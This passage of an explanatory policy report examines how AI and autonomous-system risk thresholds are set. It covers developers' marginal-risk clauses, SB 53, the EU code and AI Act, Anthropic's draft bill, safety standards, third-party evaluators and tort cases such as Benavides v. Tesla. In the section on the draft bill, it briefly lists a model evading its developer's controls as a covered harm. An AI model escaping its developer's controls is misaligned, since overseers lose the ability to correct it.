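For other hazards, the result depends on the baseline, which might be the developer's previous model, a competitor's model, internet searches or the world before capable AI. In the invented example, suppose each new model raises the attackers' success rate by 0.3 percentage points, which adds 0.9 expected deaths a year. If the developer compares each release with its predecessor, every release stays within the limit of one added death a year. After ten releases, however, attackers succeed 5% of the time, and expected deaths have risen by nine a year. If the developer had kept the original 2% success rate as its baseline, the second release would have exceeded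 the limit, with 1.8 added deaths a year.

Total risk can grow unnoticed even if no company releases a more dangerous model than its rival's. If two developers both offer models that raise attackers' success rate to 6%, each can correctly say that withdrawing its model would save nobody, because attackers would use the other one. Each model's marginal risk is therefore zero, although the two together cause 12 deaths a year.

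Several companies' frameworks allow them to consider how much risk their model adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues quote a clause in Anthropic's 2025 policy under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor released an equally dangerous model without them, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". The third version of Google DeepMind's framework added a provision on marginal risk relative to competitors. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario.

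One reasonable argument for such clauses is that holding a model back loses the developer customers and prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. But every developer can make the same argument. Koessler and colleagues also warn against counting the models that competitors are expected to release, since each company might then behave recklessly in the expectation that others will.

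The French rule for new transport systems also uses existing systems as its baseline, but that baseline tends to become safer as engineering improves, while one that follows the latest AI models becomes more dangerous as they become more capable.

The choice of baseline matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them and a developer can't withdraw every copy if its risk estimate proves wrong. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that such a model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. But most evaluations don't systematically compare models with those alternatives, and users can weaken a released model's safeguards with further training. Raman and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that using existing models as the baseline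 could let the overall risk grow exponentially. They specifically reject comparing a new open-weight release with the developer's previous one.

A better approach is to fix the baseline at a date before capable AI was widely available and limit the total risk that all models add to it. Someone would then have to divide that total among competing developers, which no company can do alone. Researchers should estimate the baseline soon, while attacks without AI are still common enough to study.

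### Severity cut-offs in law

Legislators have begun to define catastrophes in numbers. California's frontier model law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce such risks. They face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues consider it unclear what counts as a violation. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

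Jackson and colleagues' workshop paper presents SB 53 as part of a shift towards measurable "red lines", but the law quantifies only how severe an event must be, with a cut-off of fifty deaths. A risk threshold also needs a probability, and the law's phrase "foreseeable and material" doesn't specify one.

For example, suppose one model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of helping to cause an attack that kills 60 people, which is 0.00006 expected deaths a year. Another contributes to 40 deaths every year, each in a separate incident. Only the attack would be above the cut-off, although the second model causes more than 600,000 times as many expected deaths. The cut-off is still useful for deciding which events need special rules, because ordinary product and criminal law is poorly suited to mass casualties, but it can't be used to determine whether a particular model is safe enough to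 release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more demanding. It is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must define measurable tiers for each major risk, based at least partly on model capabilities, and explain which tiers are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may do so in words. This is close to Koessler and colleagues' compromise, except that the developer still chooses the acceptable level. The code also calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues point out that it doesn't define the term and that experts disagree about what qualifies.

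### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that under the bill the government could block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have to report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department would then have to persuade a federal judge to stop the release.

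TechSpot joked that, under the draft, 49 deaths and $999 million in damage apparently weren't a problem. The draft's severity cut-off doesn't define what harm is acceptable, but the joke is partly fair because the draft would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. No federal agency could therefore halt a release over harm below the cut-off, however likely that harm was.

Critics objected more strongly to the procedure than to the numbers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected their main complaints:

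- Evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft didn't mention the harm of failing to block it.
- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, while the bill would override state laws such as SB 53. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules.

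Calvin's objection may matter less in practice, since the department would base its whole case on the harm of releasing the model. The inability to set standards is more serious. Without an agreed threshold, a judge would have to decide how probable a catastrophe must be, and the next judge could decide differently.

Hashim also found improvements over an earlier bill, the FRONTIER Act, including provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's proposals "sensible policies" that Congress should act on. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other problems.

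### Who could block a model

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, Congress had three major proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

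| Measure | Who decides whether the risk is acceptable | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Developer | None |
| EU code (in force, voluntary) | Developer, which must justify its criteria | None in the code, but the AI Act lets the European Commission request a model's withdrawal |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge | Government needs a court order to block a model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Federal regulator | Government can block a model |
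| MONITOR Act | Federal regulator | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Federal regulator | Government can block a model |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three bills and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would introduce full licensing, which Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising the Trump administration's current practice. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some harms and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, during which developers may release several generations of models.

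For rare catastrophes, the most important difference between regimes may be who has to prove the case, because two regimes with the same limit could reach opposite decisions about the same model. In the invented example, the model might add anywhere from 0.44 to 324 deaths a year, depending on the inputs to the estimate. That uncertainty would favour release under Anthropic's draft, because the government would have to convince a judge that the danger was real, but it would favour delay under the MONITOR Act, because the developer would need approval first.

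A licensing regulator that demands strong evidence of safety could also hold back models that would speed up medical research or help defenders find software flaws before attackers do. A published risk threshold would limit the regulator's discretion as well as the developer's, because both would know in advance what the evidence had to show. The regulator could also publish the baseline and the number of attempted attacks that every developer must assume.

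## Using technical standards to define what is adequate

The council could require the company to follow a published technical standard instead of writing its own limit for the delivery robots. This would save the council a lot of work, because engineers have already drafted the standard. How much the council could conclude from the company's compliance depends on whether the standard requires a particular result or a particular process.

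The American braking standard for cars specifies how well a car must perform. In one test, a car travelling at 100 km/h must stop within 70 metres. A buyer therefore knows roughly how well a compliant car can brake on a dry track, however the manufacturer designed it. A process standard instead covers how a company works, such as who is responsible for safety and what records they keep. A buyer or regulator can tell that a compliant company did this work, but not how many people its product will injure.

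Standards that specify a result work well for functions that engineers can check with a few repeatable tests. But no short list of tests can cover everything a robot might encounter on a pavement, and a developer could tune its software to pass the tests the standards committee chose. Standards for autonomous systems therefore mostly specify a process, and someone else still has to decide how safe the product must be.

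### Three standards without a risk number

ISO/IEC Guide 51 is written for the committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. It also describes a loop in which engineers identify hazards, estimate the risk and reduce it until it is tolerable. This process needs a threshold for tolerable risk, but the guide doesn't provide one, so committees have to find it elsewhere.

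ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) requires organisations that develop or use AI to set their own criteria for AI risks, assess those risks and their effects on people, treat the risks, and audit themselves. Outside auditors can certify that an organisation does this, but the certificate covers its management system, not any particular product. Two robot companies could in principle both be certified even if one set its limit at 0.1 deaths a year and the other at ten.

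UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, deals more directly with the product. It requires a safety case for an autonomous vehicle or similar machine, lists many topics that the case must address, and calls for an assessor independent of the development team. It has no pass/fail criterion for safety, so the company still chooses the acceptable level of risk. But the council could read the safety case, find the chosen level and challenge the evidence for it.

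| Standard | What it fixes | Risk number | What compliance shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car braking standard | A result | None, but it sets stopping distances | The brakes can pass specified tests |
| ISO/IEC Guide 51 | Terms and a method for standards committees | None | Nothing about a particular product |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management process | None | The organisation manages AI risk systematically |
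| UL 4600 | The contents and assessment of a safety case | None | An independent assessor has examined the argument that the product is safe |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving within defined conditions. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules have two legal forms. A UN Regulation, made under a 1958 agreement, binds the countries that apply it, and they accept one another's approvals. A global technical regulation, made under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States and China, is a template that each country can choose to write into its own law.

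The binding Regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the agreement object. They have six months to do so from 30 July 2026, when the United Nations (2026) issued the treaty notice. The agreement has 62 parties, so 13 objections would block the Regulation. The template has no comparable date, because it has no legal force in a country until that country makes its own rule. Reports disagreed about when the rules take effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a date roughly a month away, while CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported that a UN official expected January 2027.

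Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the main requirements as they stood in the draft. The robotaxi company invented earlier would go through these steps:

1. It sets up a safety management system that covers development, production and use on the road. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company check the system.
2. It shows that its tests are credible. It has to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and explain the simulator's limitations.
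3. It submits a safety case arguing that its cars pose no unreasonable risk in the conditions they are designed for. The authority reviews the argument and may ask for demonstrations or more tests.
4. It monitors the cars in service, investigates safety problems and reports them to the authority. Each car also records safety data.

The second step could expose a simulator that hides the cameras' failures, but none of the steps sets a numerical limit on risk. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a collection of UN session reports, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group said the rules depend less on strict pass/fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and in-service reports. One requirement does specify a result, which is that the system's driving must not cause a collision. The Alliance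 for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that no system can guarantee this, because sensors can be obscured and cars need distance to stop.

The general benchmark is a competent and careful human driver, much as in British law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies this benchmark. The manufacturer could use a reference driver, a description of good driving behaviour or both, and authorities would not presume any of these approaches to be better.

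This freedom could change whether a system passes. Removing drunk drivers from the American statistics gave a rough benchmark of 0.65 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose one manufacturer uses that figure, while another also removes distracted and speeding drivers and arrives at 0.4. A system that causes 0.5 deaths over the same distance would meet the first manufacturer's benchmark but not the second's.

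Critics with very different interests raised this problem. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, called the comparison with a hypothetical driver insufficient without objective criteria, and also wanted independent assessment of safety cases. The carmakers agreed that nobody can currently quantify the benchmark, but added that process rules set no minimum level of safety and that outside review doesn't remove the subjectivity. They are right that a reviewer can't measure a car against an undefined driver, but a reviewer can still check many other things, such as whether the simulator's braking distances match those on the track.

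Differences between authorities may also matter. Under the 1958 agreement, a manufacturer with approval from one country can sell the car in the others without further checks, so it has a reason to apply wherever it expects the easiest review. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed harmonised audits, measurable criteria for reportable incidents and a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to a list of amendments compiled by GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Britain pointed out that the definition of a "critical occurrence", which manufacturers must report, was logically inconsistent, and that some requirements had no instructions for assessing them.

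The council could not simply require UN approval for its delivery robots, because the Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that delivery robots may need their own vehicle category in future.

### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies to a much wider range of products, though it largely leaves cars to separate vehicle-approval law. Article 9 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software or safety components in medical devices, to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify and estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must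 then be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act doesn't specify what level is acceptable.

Harmonised standards are supposed to make such general requirements usable. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to write a standard, and their joint committee on AI drafts it. If the Commission accepts the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance another way.

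The first of these standards, EN 18286, came out in July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records that the Commission's citation of it took effect on 14 October. But the standard covers a company's quality management system, so following it creates no presumption that a product's residual risk is acceptable under Article 9.

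A separate standard on risk management is meant to fill that gap but is still a draft. Germany's public comment period ended only on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the duties for high-risk systems and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For stand-alone uses such as recruitment software, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, they apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

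### Who judges that a risk is acceptable

Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the Commission's original draft of Article 9, which required companies to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". They argued that this was unworkable if read literally, since it set no sensible point at which a company could stop. They also argued that it obscured the value judgement involved in deciding when to stop, which standards committees and companies would end up making. They preferred the European Parliament's wording, which would require companies to be *reasonable* in judging a risk acceptable and to consider costs and benefits. They also wanted detailed guidance from regulators and meaningful input from the people affected.

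The final text addresses part of this. Companies must now reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and Article 9 covers only risks that they can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. But the legislators dropped the Parliament's requirement that the judgement of acceptability itself be reasonable. They also didn't specify who makes that judgement or give affected people a say in it.

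If Article 9 applied to the delivery robots, the two changes could have opposite effects. A second brake is technically feasible, so the company might have to fit it at any price. But a lawyer could argue that nobody can *reasonably* remove a risk at an exorbitant price, which would make cost relevant again. Britain's ALARP rule has the advantage of making cost an explicit factor.

The draft risk standard doesn't settle what is adequate either. Suppose one company sets its limit at 0.5 deaths a year and another at 0.3, and each builds a fleet of robots that causes 0.4. If both followed the prescribed process, the first could release its fleet and the second could not, although the fleets are equally dangerous. If the Commission cited the standard in its present form, the first company could be presumed to satisfy Article 9.

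The draft standard understandably gives no number for acceptable risk, because no single level could suit both recruitment software and a surgical robot. Companies following the draft would also have to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a company would struggle to defend a fleet far more dangerous than its rivals'. That protection is weaker when the whole industry is careless, or when a product has no rivals. A regulator could improve on this by publishing acceptable risk levels for particular types of product and leaving the standard to define how companies show that they meet them.

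### Delay and industry influence

The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), legislators cited the standards' late preparation as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The delay in writing these voluntary standards thus contributed to a delay in the law.

To speed up their work, the standards bodies can skip the final vote on a standard under a temporary measure if the earlier consultation has a positive outcome, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then leave comments from that consultation for the next version. If a disability group objected to how companies may set their risk criteria, the committee could publish the standard first and deal with the objection later, after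 companies had built their procedures around the published text.

Technology can also change while a committee works. The UN rules took about a decade to prepare, and in October 2026 Japan was already asking how to apply them to cars in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to decisions. It can be hard to find out why a car with such a model crashed, and a safety case with a separate explanation for each component may not fit the model.

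Companies also have a large influence on the drafting, because they employ many of the experts and can pay them to attend meetings for years. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in 2025 that more than half of the members it identified on the European AI committee represented companies or consultancies. Membership alone doesn't prove that they weakened the standards. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in drafting EN 18286 from the beginning. But a few consumer experts can't follow every working group. Companies with different products and safety records can also agree more easily on a requirement with no number.

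### Paper compliance

A company can also be certified to a process standard and still sell a dangerous product. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while holding certification for its quality system. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. The EU's Court of Justice recounted in its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment that the certifier never inspected the business records or had the implants examined. The court held that certifiers had no general duty to do either, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device might not comply.

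That was fraud, which is hard for any system of checks to catch. An honest company can have a milder version of the problem if its staff spend their time completing the required documents and stop looking for hazards the documents don't mention. Consumer Reports warned that safety cases could become a documentation exercise if only the manufacturer decided whether its cars were safe enough. Under the AI Act, most companies providing stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own compliance, without an outside body.

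### Licensed private evaluators

Few regulators have enough specialists to examine every AI system themselves. In *Regulatory Markets*, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark (2023) propose that governments license private regulators to do much of this work. The government would set the required outcomes, and AI companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator of their choice. These regulators would compete to develop better and cheaper methods of oversight. The government would check whether they achieved the required outcomes and withdraw licences from those that didn't. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed a version of this in which certified developers would also gain some protection in lawsuits.

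For the delivery robots, the council might set a limit of 0.3 deaths a year and let licensed evaluators design the tests. An elected body would make the value judgement while specialists did the technical work. Private evaluators could also pay higher salaries than the council and update their tests as soon as the software changed, without waiting for a standards committee.

The main danger is that companies will choose whichever evaluator is easiest to satisfy, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill also feared. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by overseeing the evaluators. Judging evaluators by outcomes is practical when results appear quickly, but it would take ten years without a death to show that the robots met the 0.3 limit. A lax evaluator of frontier models might look as good as a strict one until a catastrophe. The government would therefore have to inspect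 the evaluators' work as well as the outcomes.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows that the way evaluators are chosen and paid can greatly affect how truthfully they report. Industrial plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some plants at random, pay them from a central pool and have other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors hired by the plants tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. Auditors under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

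Factory emissions are easier to measure than the safety of an AI system, so the effect might be smaller for AI evaluators. But the council could copy most of the arrangement by collecting a fee from the robot company, assigning an evaluator at random and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests. It would also need to give the evaluators a definite limit. The auditors in Gujarat could check emissions against a legal maximum, but neither UL 4600 nor the draft European standard sets a maximum for risk.

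## How courts judge whether a developer took enough care

If a delivery robot kills a pedestrian, the victim's family can sue even if no law or standard set a maximum risk. A court then has to decide whether the company should have made its robots safer, so it applies a threshold that nobody wrote down before the robots went into service. The family could argue that the company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care, or that the robot was a defective product.

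To win in negligence, the family usually has to show that each of these is more likely than not:

- The company owed the victim a duty of care. A company that runs vehicles on public pavements clearly owes one to pedestrians. It is less clear whether an AI developer owes one to people whom a criminal harms with its model's help.
- The company breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have.
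- The breach caused the harm, and harm of that kind was foreseeable.
- The victim suffered a loss for which courts award compensation. Death and injury qualify, but purely financial losses often don't, which would defeat many strangers' claims over software agents.

### Judge Hand's formula

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the second element as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo of flour. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for that. Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is careless if:

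B < P × L

Hand used no figures, but concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during working hours.

This is the same test as cost-benefit analysis, so the verdict on the robots' second brake depends on the value the court places on a death. At $2 million per death, the brake's burden of $1.5 million a year exceeds the $0.4 million loss it prevents, and the company isn't negligent for leaving it off. At $10 million per death, the prevented loss is $2 million, and the company is negligent. The US Department of Transportation uses more than $13 million in its own analyses, but no court has to adopt that figure.

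Hand's formula also needs a usable probability. For the AI model whose added deaths ranged from 0.44 to 324 a year, the expected loss at $10 million per death would be between $4.4 million and $3.2 billion a year. A court couldn't use the formula to decide whether that developer should have spent $100 million a year to remove the risk.

Jurors seldom do this arithmetic. Judges usually tell them to consider what a reasonably careful company would have done, and each juror decides privately how to weigh a life against the cost. That makes verdicts hard to predict, but it lets jurors consider things the formula leaves out, such as who bears the risk.

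Even a family that proves the developer was careless may fail to prove that the carelessness caused the death. The second brake would prevent half of the deaths, so based on the statistics alone, the chance that it would have saved any particular victim is exactly 50%. In Florida a judge must rule for the defendant if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced", according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). The family would therefore need evidence about the crash itself, such as a log showing that the robot's only brake had failed.

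### When the whole industry leaves out a precaution

The company might reply that all its rivals use one brake too. Hand considered this kind of defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off the American east coast. Crews of other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but these two tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply them. The court still held the owner liable, because a receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

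A firm that matches its rivals can therefore use their practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as a complete defence. The evidence deserves some weight because an established industry has often learned from its accidents. It is weaker in a young industry, where firms may have copied one another or all skipped the same precaution to save money. Once one competitor fits a second brake, the others will find it much harder to argue that it is impractical.

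The same reasoning is a problem for frontier developers whose safety frameworks let them relax safeguards when a competitor has none. A judge who followed *The T.J. Hooper* could conclude that both developers were careless.

### What makes a product defective

American courts recognise three kinds of product defect. A robot has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a cracked brake disc, and a design defect if the fault is in the plans used to build every robot. The third kind is inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about AI mostly concern design and warnings.

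The order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida describes Florida's two tests for design defects. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product isn't reasonably safe without it.

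The robots could fail the consumer-expectations test but pass the risk-utility test. Jurors might decide that people expect a delivery robot to stop for a pedestrian, whatever a second brake costs. Under the risk-utility test, the company could point to the $1.5 million cost, much as it would under Hand's formula. In theory, a product claim doesn't require proof of fault, but in a design case the risk-utility test brings back most of the negligence argument.

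Both tests are hard to apply to AI. People have few settled expectations of a new technology, and a company's advertising can raise them. An alternative design is much harder to describe for a neural network that misjudged a pedestrian than for a brake, because an expert may be unable to say what different training would have prevented the mistake.

### Complying with a standard

Breaking a safety regulation can be enough to establish fault or a defect, but complying with one usually counts only as evidence for the manufacturer. Courts treat most regulations as minimum requirements. Under federal vehicle-safety law, a carmaker that meets every standard can still be liable for a dangerous design.

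Florida gives compliance more weight. Its courts presume that a product isn't defective if it met government safety rules that were a condition of sale and were meant to prevent the harm in question. The plaintiff can rebut this presumption. If the manufacturer violated such a rule, courts instead presume that the product is defective. Meeting or violating a private standard such as UL 4600 wouldn't create either presumption.

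Compliance with regulations is occasionally a complete defence. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. This defence will rarely help makers of autonomous systems while regulators have set so few specific requirements for those systems.

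In front of a jury, a safety case will usually help the company more than a certificate for its management process, but it might also show that the company knew about the second brake and rejected it to save money. In experiments that the economist W. Kip Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors tended to punish companies for weighing safety against cost at all. This gives companies a bad reason to avoid writing down a risk threshold, but a company without one would still have to explain why it never estimated how many people its robots would kill.

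### Software under the new EU directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which replaces rules from 1985, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

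A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider foreseeable use, relevant safety requirements and the product's ability to keep learning after its release. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data that they don't use professionally. If a software agent destroyed a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of recovering them. A company whose accounts the agent deleted would have to rely on its contract or other law.

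The most important changes for opaque systems concern proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a judge can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Judges must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence,
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm, or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court will then presume it. This should help most in countries such as Germany, where claimants normally need stronger proof. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

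Following a harmonised standard isn't a defence in itself. A manufacturer escapes liability if obeying a legal requirement caused the defect, or if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict the second defence. A manufacturer that controls its product's updates also remains responsible for defects that an update introduces, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety.

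### Benavides v. Tesla

The first federal jury verdict on a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, came in August 2025. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible, so the system is much less autonomous than a robotaxi.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but sounded no alarm and never applied its emergency brakes. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was severely injured.

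McGee admitted that he hadn't been looking and that watching the road was his job. Tesla argued that he alone had caused the crash. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot should have had three features, listed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla:

- geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
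- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The case for geofencing was the strongest. Tesla's own manual told drivers to use the steering function only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. Federal crash investigators had recommended in 2017 that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. According to the plaintiffs' experts, General Motors already did so, just as at least one company in the industry had already taken the precaution in *The T.J. Hooper*.

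McGee's record also suggested that Tesla's checks on driver attention were weak. Autopilot had locked him out for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned the car. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that a driver could end a lockout by shifting into park and then back into drive.

Tesla's best argument was that Autopilot might not have caused the crash. Drivers were distracted by their phones long before Autopilot existed, and others had run the same stop sign without it. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have crashed anyway. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs didn't have to disprove this. They needed evidence that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the crash, and their experts had testified that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent. She sent the claims of defective design and inadequate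 warning to the jury, neither of which required proof that Tesla had been negligent.

### How the jury divided the blame

Jurors held McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The jurors set total compensation at $129 million (Michigan Public, 2025), and Tesla owed only its share. The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports that $59 million of the total was for the suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, which leaves $70 million for Angulo.

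| | Jury's total | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| **Total** | **$329 million** | **$242.6 million** |

At $59 million per death, the lives saved by the robots' second brake would be worth $11.8 million a year under Hand's formula, almost eight times the brake's cost. But a judge would have good reason not to use that figure, because a jury's award compensates one family for its grief and isn't designed to measure what a city should spend to reduce a small risk to everyone.

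The victims were bystanders, and this mattered a great deal. As Marquette Law School points out, a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla in most states. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, so Tesla had a weaker legal incentive to protect its customers than to protect bystanders. A robotaxi company has no driver to blame, but it could still blame other motorists or a careless pedestrian.

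Punitive damages made up more than four-fifths of the total against Tesla. Florida allows them only with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and in car cases the conduct must show a disregard for life equivalent to manslaughter. Compliance helps a defendant more against punitive damages than against compensatory ones. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had rejected punitive damages in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, partly because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Judge Bloom distinguished that decision because she had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, could have fixed it, and had seen other manufacturers avoid it.

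### The appeal

In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The appeal is still pending (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

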